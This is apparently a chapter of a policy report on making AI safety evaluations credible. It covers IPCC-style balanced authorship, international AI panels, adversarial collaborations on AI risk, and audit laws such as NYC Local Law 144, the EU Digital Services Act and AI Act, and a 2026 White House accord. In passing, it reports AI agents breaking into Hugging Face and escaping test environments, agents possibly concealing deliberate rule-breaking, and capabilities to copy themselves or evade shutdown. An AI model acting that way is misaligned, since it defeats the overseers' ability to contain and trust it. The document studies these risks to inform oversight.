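Medical researchers began registering trials in large numbers when journals threatened not to publish unregistered ones. Vaccaro wants AI conferences, journals and funders to apply similar pressure, which might work on academics. But developers publish safety results in their own reports, which no editor can reject. The AI Evaluator Forum could add registration to the standard it sets for evaluators. Government institutes could refuse to be named in a developer's report unless it listed every test the developer had registered, including those with no result.

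## Balanced authorship: the IPCC and panels on AI

A public register can prove that an evaluator followed its plan, but not that the plan was fair. Optimists about AI may suspect that the plan's authors wanted an alarming result, while pessimists may suspect that they wanted a clean report. The IPCC tries to prevent such suspicions by choosing its authors carefully.

Balanced authorship means choosing an assessment's authors to represent the main regions, disciplines and viewpoints. It doesn't guarantee consensus, since a varied group may fail to agree, and consensus among like-minded authors can be wrong. It also doesn't make a report neutral. The IPCC considers a report neutral if it describes what a policy would probably do without advising governments whether to adopt it, and authors who all thought alike could write such a report too.

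Balanced authors can give more weight to better-supported views. If 19 sound studies find that warming makes heatwaves more frequent and one finds that it doesn't, they should describe the outlier, try to explain its result, and still conclude that it does. Giving each side half the pages would mislead readers.

### How the IPCC writes a report

Governments first approve an outline. They and accredited observer organisations then nominate authors. The bureau of each working group, a committee elected by governments, picks from the nominees and can add others. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), each team should aim to reflect the range of scientific, technical and socio-economic views. It should also include people with and without IPCC experience, both men and women, and normally at least two authors from developing countries. The bureau has to report how far it achieved these aims.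 For its sixth assessment, which it finished in 2023, the IPCC chose 721 authors from 2,858 nominees.

IPCC authors draft their chapters from published research. They must point out competing views that have significant scientific support. If they cannot reconcile a scientifically valid view with the consensus, the IPCC (2024) requires them to record that view in the report.

Outsiders then comment in three rounds. The IPCC gives these figures for the sixth assessment's volume on physical science, which had 234 authors:

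| Draft | Who comments | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Experts | 23,462 |
| Second draft | Experts and governments | 51,387 |
| Final draft of the summary | Governments | 3,158 |

That makes 78,007 comments, or about 333 for each author, from 1,891 experts and 47 governments. Almost anybody can comment, because the IPCC (2024) lets reviewers declare their own expertise. The authors must reply in writing to every comment on the first two drafts, and the IPCC (2024) later publishes the replies. Each chapter also has two to four review editors who did not write any of it. Part of their job is to make sure the text reflects genuine controversies (InterAcademy Partnership, 2025).

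Authors can reject comments, and they reject many, but a critic can look up an objection and the authors' reason for dismissing it. *Peer Review*, a scholarly chapter on the IPCC's review process, describes it as the most extensive and open in the history of science. The chapter also raises the question, which the IPCC has not resolved, of how to deal responsibly with a growing number of comments, some of which dispute the whole basis of the report.

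IPCC authors grade their findings in fixed terms. They rate their confidence from "very low" to "very high", depending on how strong the evidence is and how well it agrees. When they can estimate a probability, they use "likely" for at least 66%, "very likely" for at least 90% and "virtually certain" for at least 99%. AI developers have no such scale, so when OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out a "Critical" cyber rating for Astra, a reader could take that to mean a probability of 2% or of 60%.

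Finally, government delegates approve the summary line by line, which can take two weeks. They accept the underlying chapters as a whole. The authors attend the session and can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters.

### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

In 2007 the IPCC's volume on the effects of climate change rated the likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 as "very high" if warming continued at its current rate. The Himalayas have far too much ice to melt that quickly. The date came from a report by WWF, an environmental group, which had taken it from a 1999 magazine article about an Indian glaciologist's views. An older study had given 2350 as the date by which most of the world's glacier area outside the polar regions might be gone, so somebody may have put the digits in the wrong order.

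Reviewers, including the Japanese government, had questioned the passage, but the authors left the date in. It appeared on one page of a nearly 1,000-page volume and not in the summary, so governments did not review it line by line. In late 2009, an Indian government paper disputed the claims of rapid melting, and the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed the paper as "voodoo science". The IPCC admitted the mistake in January 2010.

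The United Nations and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of the world's science academies, to review how the IPCC worked. Its report of August 2010 judged the process successful overall. But it found that authors had expressed high confidence in some statements with little evidence behind them, and it wanted review editors to make sure that authors dealt with serious comments. The IPCC also had no conflict-of-interest policy at all, even though critics were attacking Pachauri for advising companies. (An inquiry by KPMG found no sign that he had profited personally.)

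In response, the IPCC tightened its rules on unpublished sources, review editors and the range of views. At a meeting in May 2011, it adopted a procedure for correcting errors and a conflict-of-interest policy. Authors now have to disclose their interests. The policy distinguishes a conflict of interest, which means that someone could gain materially from a report's conclusions, from a bias, which means only that they hold a strong opinion. The IPCC handles bias by putting people with other opinions on the same team.

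AI testing needs the same distinction, because rules about fees don't address an evaluator's opinions. The IPCC addresses opinions by having people who disagree work together.

The remedy works less well when an author has to judge his own work. Also in May 2011, the IPCC announced that renewable sources could supply close to 80% of the world's energy by mid-century. Critics soon noticed that the figure came from a scenario by a Greenpeace employee, who was also a lead author of the chapter that assessed it. He and his many co-authors on the chapter had looked at 164 scenarios, but the IPCC led its press release with his, which was one of the most optimistic.

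### Too cautious, or closed to dissenters

People who think the IPCC is too cautious mostly blame the governments. According to *Governmental Approval*, oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed even the term "fossil fuel" to draw attention away from the main causes of climate change. In 2014 Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had led the writing of a chapter on international cooperation, complained that governments had deleted almost 75% of the text on his subject from the summary. Delegates had removed whatever made any one government uncomfortable. The chapter itself was left unchanged, but few ministers read the chapters. *Politics of Approval* traces how sentences from the summary end up in speeches and news reports.

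Scientists can be too cautious even without pressure from governments. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. It left out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets, because its scientists did not think they knew enough to estimate it. Readers could easily take 59 centimetres for the worst case. Later reports that included more of this effect gave higher figures. The IPCC has also erred in the other direction. Its first report, in 1990, projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions kept growing, but the world has warmed by about 0.2°C per decade since.

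The complaint that the IPCC shuts out dissenters rests mainly on an email. In 2004 Phil Jones, a British climatologist who was co-leading a chapter, told a colleague that he would keep two papers out of the next report "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is". Hackers published the message in 2009. But both papers appear in the finished report, and a British inquiry found no behaviour that undermined the IPCC's conclusions. John Christy and Richard Lindzen, two well-known American sceptics, were lead authors of the 2001 report. Chris Landsea, a hurricane researcher, resigned from the next one because he thought the scientist leading his chapter had publicly blamed global warming for hurricanes without good evidence.

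The evidence that governments weaken the summaries is stronger than the evidence that the bureau excludes dissenting scientists, because anyone can compare a summary with the draft that went into the meeting. When the bureau never picks a scientist, there is no deleted text to find, and a rule requiring "the range of views" doesn't specify how many dissenters a team of 15 should have.

### Who believes the climate assessments

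Most surveys ask about climate scientists in general, not the IPCC. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey of Americans, 70% of liberal Democrats said they trusted climate scientists a lot to give full and accurate information about the causes of climate change, compared with 15% of conservative Republicans. By then the IPCC had published five full assessments. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC, although American delegates under presidents of both parties had approved its summaries.

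Nobody knows how wide the gap would be if hand-picked activists had written the assessments, so these figures don't prove that balance is useless. But they suggest that few voters trust a report because of how its authors were nominated. Governments seem to care more. Saudi Arabia and the Marshall Islands, for example, use the same summary when they negotiate over climate policy, because both helped produce it.

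### The International AI Safety Report

The closest thing in AI to an IPCC assessment is a report that grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the second full edition. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated one member of an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, chairs the project. He and the other independent experts had full discretion over the content.

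Governments therefore advise on this report but do not approve it, so ministers can't strike out sentences and don't have to stand by them. Britain has more influence than other countries because it commissioned the report and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat that supports the writers, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. The institute also tests AI models, and the contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* include someone from Apollo Research, another evaluator. Evaluators know the subject best, but they are helping to assess how well their own methods work.

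The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* sets the rule that the report should acknowledge where and why experts disagree. The 2026 edition does this mostly by describing the range of opinion. It reports that experts differ widely on how likely humans are to lose control of AI, and it treats a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration as all plausible before 2030. It does not grade its findings on a scale like the IPCC's, so readers learn that experts disagree but not which way the report's writers think the evidence leans. It also has no counterpart to the IPCC's published replies to reviewers.

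People on both sides of the debate have taken part. The first full edition, in January 2025, listed among its advisers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who both fear that AI could destroy humanity. Its contributors also included Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI will change society more gradually, as earlier technologies did. In the 2024 interim version, Ireland's nominee recorded his worry that the language made the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition, TIME reported.

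An optimist can also object to the choice of Bengio as chair, because he has warned for years that advanced AI might escape human control and the chair of such a report has much more influence than any one adviser. A pessimist might reply that somebody has to lead it and that almost everyone in the field has an opinion. Appointing an optimist as co-chair would have addressed the objection more directly.

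### The United Nations panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader mandate, covering the benefits of AI as well as its dangers. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, from more than 2,600 applicants. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The members serve until February 2029, Minkara notes, and must report to the UN annually. The UN says the panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy".

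Geography strongly shaped the membership. The United States and China, whose companies build nearly all the leading models, have two members each, and the rest come from countries as different as Burkina Faso, Latvia and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Members serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) promised a "balanced" analysis, meaning that it would judge data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". Balanced authorship is supposed to reduce the need for such promises about how members will think, by having authors with different biases work together. The panel's membership rules ensure a mix of nationalities but not of opinions about AI risk.

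The report covers seven fields, from science and health to human rights and the control of AI agents. A disclaimer describes it as a "broad consensus" and adds that members need not endorse every point. Readers cannot tell which points some members rejected, or how many did. By contrast, an IPCC author with a valid dissenting view has the right to have it included in the text.

The co-chairs were less even-handed in their remarks at the launch. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that Bengio warned that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, and that Ressa warned that humanity would miss the technology's benefits if it continued on its current course. According to SpaceDaily, the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, had promised in February that the panel would bring "less hype, less fear".

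The most detailed criticism comes from Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a group of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he points out that four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, although governments had widely agreed that the panel must be independent of the industry. The resolution that created the panel also didn't specify who would write its rules of procedure. The IPCC's member governments decide its rules, including those on conflicts of interest. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say over the new panel too, but richer countries refused.

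The other big difference is speed. The IPCC takes six or seven years to produce an assessment, and an AI report that took that long would describe models nobody used any more. The UN panel reports every year and issues short briefs in between, though Oweke notes that the briefs go through less scientific scrutiny.

The first brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI appeared on September 21, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The brief's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives two readings of the incident. The "default interpretation" is that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious reading blames the way developers now train agents, which may leave some of them pursuing their own goals, breaking safety rules on purpose and concealing it. The panel also said it was not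 predicting a severe loss of control.

The brief lays out the dispute quite well, since an optimist could accept the first reading and a pessimist the second, but it does less to settle it. The press release also says that the traditional way of safeguarding AI "is unravelling", which is a much stronger claim than that basic security has failed. Bengio chairs or co-chairs both of the main international assessments of AI, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate panels would be.

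### Sceptics and worried experts in one study

Adversarial collaboration balances viewpoints directly. People who disagree design a study together and settle in advance what evidence would change their minds. Their nationality and discipline don't matter much, but each side must be represented by people who hold its view.

The best-known attempt at a balanced panel on AI risk took place in April and May 2023, just after the release of GPT-4. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research organisation, brought together 11 sceptics and 11 worried experts. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The institute recruited the worried experts through the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement, so they were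 not a random sample of worried people.

Over eight weeks the participants read, argued online, held video calls and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried expert 31. They all estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, but not mainly because of the sceptics. Of the six worried experts who lowered their estimates, three cited the new attention to AI risk from politicians and the public.

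Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments does not explain the stalemate. The groups also agreed on some large questions. Both thought AI was about 90% likely to surpass humans at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, such as the loss of half the human population. They disagreed mostly about timing. The median worried expert expected AI to replace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

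The researchers then looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates. The table shows four of them, with each group's median forecasts.

| What might happen by 2030 | Chance that it will (sceptics / worried) | Sceptics' risk estimate if it does / doesn't | Worried group's risk estimate if it does / doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% / 25% | 1% / 0.1% | 25% / 23% |
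| Superforecasters come to think extinction from AI at least 5% likely | 5% / 30% | 1% / 0.02% | 28% / 17% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% / 20% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 6% / 32% |
| The US government requires tests before an AI system's release | 10% / 80% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 21% / 21% |

The question expected to do most to bring the groups together was whether an evaluator would find the danger. The researchers paired every sceptic with every worried expert, and for 49 of the 121 pairs no other question would narrow the gap more. But in a typical pair, they expected the answer to shrink the gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points, or 5%. Most of that would come from the evaluator finding nothing, which would reassure the worried expert a little. If the evaluator did find the danger, this pair would end up further apart, because the worried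 expert's estimate would rise by far more than the sceptic's.

Members of the worried group disagreed about what an alarm would mean. Some would be more afraid because dangerous AI had arrived sooner than they expected, while others would be relieved that testers had caught it in time. A sceptic objected that a model might meet all three conditions only "barely". A developer or evaluator who assumes that everybody will read a result the same way is likely to be wrong.

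Neither group's median estimate depended on whether the government required tests. Each group would learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves. The sceptics would not react at all if leading safety researchers became less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues found that this change among researchers would push the groups apart more than any other event before 2030.

Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* disagreed about what to make of the sceptics not changing their minds. One suggested that the worried experts rely on long chains of reasoning because anyone who predicts a break with history has no precedents to cite. Another agreed that this was probably the explanation, but replied that an argument is probably weak if it fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records. The dispute is partly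 about whether people who forecast elections and oil prices well can also forecast AI well. The institute later checked forecasts from its 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The experts were closer, but neither group did well, and the result is little evidence about the risk of extinction.

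The crux about METR remains open until the end of 2030. METR's report on four AI companies in early 2026 found that their agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment but could not make it hard to shut down, so they did not meet the last of the three conditions. Agents broke into Hugging Face that summer. It would be better to agree before 2030 on whether evidence of this sort counts as a yes.

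### Other adversarial collaborations

Work in other fields suggests that opponents who collaborate rarely convert each other but often produce a better study. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About 34% said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. One scholar said of people's minds, "They just open them a little wider." Most found the work harder than an ordinary project but thought the result was better, and had few serious quarrels. But no one from a collapsed project replied, so the survey probably makes the method look easier than it is. Tetlock and Clark are also among the method's leading promoters.

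An ambitious recent example is *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). Global neuronal workspace theory holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the front of the brain playing a large part. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to tightly integrated activity, mainly towards the back of the brain. The team included leading supporters of both theories as well as neutral researchers. Before collecting data, they agreed on the experiments, the rival predictions and how to interpret the results.

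They needed such an agreement because earlier research had shown that a study's design was enough to predict which theory it would support, as Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?* explains. AI testing may have the same weakness, because a tester who expects danger is likely to choose tools and scenarios that bring it out.

The experiment measured the brains of 256 people in three ways, and the results contradicted a prediction of each theory. When a picture disappeared from view, the front of the brain did not show the burst of activity that the first theory predicted. The back of the brain did not show the sustained synchrony that the second theory required. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that the group declined to name a winner and that supporters of the first theory published their own reading of the data. The agreement signed in advance let everyone else see what that side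 had originally predicted, though it didn't stop that side from arguing afterwards.

Compromise can also spoil a test. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from another of these projects, warns that rivals looking for an experiment on which every theory makes a prediction may settle for one that is peripheral to all the theories. In AI, both camps might agree on a quiz about computer security without learning whether the model can break into a bank's computers.

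### A test that both camps sign

An evaluator could invite a few respected optimists and pessimists about AI to design a dangerous-capability test and, before anyone runs it, sign an interpretation of each possible result. They could disagree about how dangerous AI is, as long as they agreed on how often the test would flag a dangerous model and how often it would flag a safe one.

If they settle on a 90% chance of an alarm for a dangerous model and a 5% chance for a safe one, an alarm is 18 times as likely from a dangerous model (0.90 ÷ 0.05). It should therefore multiply anybody's odds of danger by 18. A pessimist who starts at 40% has odds of 2 to 3, which become 12 to 1, or about 92%. The optimist from the earlier example, who starts at 5%, rises to about 49%. After a clean report, the pessimist should fall to about 7% and the optimist to about 0.6%.

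The two began 35 percentage points apart. A clean report would narrow the gap to about 6 points, but an alarm would widen it to 43, even if both reacted exactly as they had promised. The worried experts and sceptics of 2023 had the same problem. So a panel hasn't necessarily failed if its members still disagree at the end. An optimist whose estimate has risen from 5% to 49% has reason to support precautions that seemed pointless before.

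For a test of hacking ability, the signed statement might read like this:

> We disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, but we agree that the test network, with its security staff on duty, resembles that of a medium-sized company. If Model M takes control of the network in at least three of ten runs, we will both state publicly that the model can attack such companies without human help. If it fails in all ten, after the agreed elicitation effort, we will both state that it probably could not do so reliably at the time of the test. If it succeeds once or twice, we will each publish our own interpretation.

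The optimist has insisted that the test include security staff, who were missing from AISI's Zero Energy network, and so can't complain later that they were absent. The pessimist has insisted on a serious effort to elicit the model's capabilities. Either of them could still back out after an unwelcome result, but they would have to do it publicly and under their own name.

A developer or evaluator choosing the members could pick people unlikely to challenge it. The 2023 study suggests that the members should instead be people whose change of mind would surprise their allies, since people learn most when someone on their own side changes their mind. Each camp could nominate several candidates, and the other could pick those it found most reasonable. A worried expert whom optimists half respect is more useful here than one they ignore. Optimists may be harder to recruit, because someone who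 thinks a danger is imaginary has little reason to spend months testing for it. In the 2023 study, however, the sceptics worked more than twice as many hours as the worried experts.

The two sides may also fail to agree on a test. A neutral arbiter could set a deadline and, if they miss it, have the evaluator run both sides' versions. Some of the projects in the survey by Isch and colleagues used such an arbiter. Running both versions is practical on a simulated network, but it would be much harder for a biological test that needs human volunteers and months in a laboratory.

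The panel could not realistically negotiate any of this in the week before a release, so it would need standing tests, which it might revise twice a year as models become too capable for them. It should probably begin with hacking, because a model either takes control of a network or doesn't. The two camps would have far more to argue about with a claim such as "this model would resist being shut down", beginning with what counts as resisting.

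## Audits technology companies already face or have promised

Governments have already borrowed parts of financial auditing to oversee technology companies. They started with hiring software and social networks, and more recently added the most capable AI models.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City was the first place in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial software. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions only if an independent auditor has checked it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

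Under the city's rules, an independent auditor must be capable of objective and impartial judgement and must have had no part in using, developing or distributing the tool. During the audit, the auditor may not work for the employer or the software's seller, or have a significant financial interest in either. This excludes auditors who check their own work, as Andersen did at Enron. But auditors need no licence, and the employer or the seller still chooses and pays the auditor and can keep the same one indefinitely.

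The audit centres on an "impact ratio", which *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines as the rate at which a tool selects members of one race or gender, divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool picks 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

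The law says much less about how to do the work. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that it leaves open how the auditor gets access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who worked with the law for *Auditing Work*, and found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and software sellers. Two people at the audit firm Eticas, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also list the reliability of the data among the law's problems. (Their firm has built software to help employers comply.)

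### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Few audits appeared. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for audit reports and notices to job applicants. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices from 13.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and lets each employer decide whether its own tool does so. An employer that decides it is exempt doesn't have to tell anyone. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer uses no tool, uses an exempt one or is ignoring the law, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Groves and colleagues blame industry lobbying, which narrowed the law's definition until most companies thought their tools were exempt.

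Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may be fair, but an employer that saw a bad ratio also had good reason to decide that the law didn't apply to it, because publishing the figure could invite a discrimination suit. The published audits may therefore make hiring tools look fairer than they are, just as the published trials of antidepressants made the drugs look more effective than they were.

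New York State's Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies and found one breach. The Comptroller's staff found 17 possible breaches that the department had missed, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). If all 17 were real, the department had caught one of 18 breaches, or about 6%. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

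The department did little checking on its own initiative and handled complaints badly, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Applicants often don't know that software has screened them (Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025), so complaints were never likely to reveal much. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

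The fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500 for repeated violations. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so an employer with an unaudited tool could owe more than $500,000 after a year. But there is so little checking that few employers have reason to expect a fine.

An AI testing law could avoid the worst of this by stating which developers it covers, for instance by listing them or setting a threshold that outsiders can check. It could also require any developer that claims an exemption to file its reasons. Outsiders could then tell whether a developer with no report had claimed an exemption or failed to comply.

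### Yearly audits of Europe's largest platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act copies financial auditing much more closely. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. The European Commission publishes a list of them, so none can decide for itself that it is exempt. Their duties include assessing and reducing the risks their services pose to children, elections and public health. Article 37 requires each to pay for an independent audit of its compliance at least once a year.

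Several of the article's rules come straight from accounting:

- The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, answer questions, and not obstruct or improperly influence the audit.
- The auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, and must not sell it any for 12 months afterwards.
- The same organisation may not audit a platform for more than ten years in a row.
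- The fee may not depend on the result.

The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the auditor could not examine something, it must explain why. Unless the opinion is positive, the platform has a month to adopt the recommendations or justify refusing them. The platform must publish the report within three months of receiving it, but may remove confidential information. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules.

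The first audit reports came out in late 2024. Most of the largest platforms had hired big accounting or consulting firms. EY audited Google's services and Meta's, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Wikipedia used Holistic AI, a small specialist company. EY was also the financial auditor of Meta and of Google's parent company. Article 37 allows this, although it means EY could lose two sets of fees from a client instead of one. No auditor will have to step down under the ten-year limit before about 2033.

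Many platforms received a negative overall opinion, but under the Commission's rules a single negative finding makes the whole opinion negative. A platform with a fault in its archive of advertisements could therefore get the same grade as one that had ignored most of its duties. Still, auditors chosen and paid by the platforms were willing to put bad findings on the public record, which pollution auditors in Gujarat rarely did. One likely reason is that the Commission reads the reports and can check them against its own investigations. Another is that many of the faults may have been cheap to fix.

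Before the first reports appeared, legal scholars doubted that the audits would be thorough. In *Taming the few* (2021), Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt warned that a market with only a few, very large clients could make auditors dependent on them. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), Terzis, Veale and Gaumann expected traditional audit firms to dominate, and feared that these firms' standard procedures, tight timetables and subcontracting would crowd out more ambitious technical work. Daphne Keller, a lawyer at Stanford University, argued in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (2024) that audits push platforms towards whatever is easy to count and document.

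This problem arises because some of the act's duties are so vague. For example, a platform must reduce its risks by "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. An auditor can easily confirm that the platform wrote a risk assessment and held the right meetings. Establishing whether its video recommendations are making teenagers ill is much harder, and there is no accepted level of harm above which the audit opinion should be "negative".

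The Commission opened its first big case, an investigation of X, in December 2023, almost a year before X's first audit report came out. It fined the company €120 million in December 2025. The audits may have helped less visibly, by prompting platforms to fix problems before the auditor arrived. But even the best-designed audit law in technology has mostly produced evidence about procedures.

### The EU's code for general-purpose AI

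The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for "systemic" risks, such as help with weapons or loss of human control, but it doesn't expressly require outside testing. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice as a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified, independent external evaluators test each of these models, in addition to testing the models themselves.

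The promise has two exceptions. A developer may skip the outside test if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. It may also skip the test if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment.

Both exceptions are sensible, since a small update shouldn't need months of testing and a developer can't hire evaluators if none are available. But the developer makes the first judgement about whether its model is safer than the last one. Because evaluators are so scarce, a developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny might also quite easily fail to find any. Under the code, evaluators should have relevant expertise and good information security, but there is no equivalent of Article 37's ten-year limit or its 12-month ban on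 other work.

Developers that sign the code must send the Commission any outside evaluators' reports along with their own, or explain why they have none. The public gets a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Under the code, developers should also give some outside researchers free access after release, and not retaliate against them for testing in good faith.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, xAI signed the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that has not signed must still comply with the AI Act, but can try to show that it complies in its own way.

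Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the act with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and can fine a developer that refuses them access. This power comes closer to mandated access than anything in American law, but only the Commission can invoke it, not an evaluator hired by the developer.

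### California and New York State

State laws in America require developers to describe their use of outside reviewers but don't require them to hire any. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, though they could apparently comply by reporting that they had used none.

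An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed. The law does forbid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer would therefore risk a penalty for falsely claiming to have had an outside test, but not for going without one.

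New York State's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, largely follows California's law after amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated. Its penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Such disclosure helps readers who know what to look for and could embarrass a developer whose rivals all use evaluators, but it doesn't change who chooses the evaluator or what the evaluator may see.

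### The White House accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the most prominent promise of outside audits in America, is not backed by any law. President Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page text on September 29, 2026. The executives were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build AI models, did not sign.

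Each company committed itself to four "layers" of controls and audits, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) and Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quote or summarise:

1. The company will set up "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. These must cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models don't break into computer systems.
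2. An internal team will check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors will receive reports from all these people and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The wording about break-ins followed several actual break-ins. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments.

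The accord covers models during training and inside the company, which many earlier outside tests didn't reach. But the third commitment concerns whether a company's controls work as the company intended, so an auditor could truthfully report that weak controls were working as designed. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* proposes a similar check, in which an outsider reviews whether a developer is following its own safety framework. This can usefully expose broken promises, but a developer whose framework promises little can pass too.

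Unlike a listed company's audit committee, the board committee doesn't have to choose the auditor or set its pay. Such a committee can achieve little if it rarely talks to the auditor, as happened at Enron. At Meta, Zuckerberg also controls a majority of the votes that elect the directors.

The accord contained no dates. Companies and officials agreed on some at a meeting on December 3, according to The Jerusalem Post and Stan:

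| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for its internal controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

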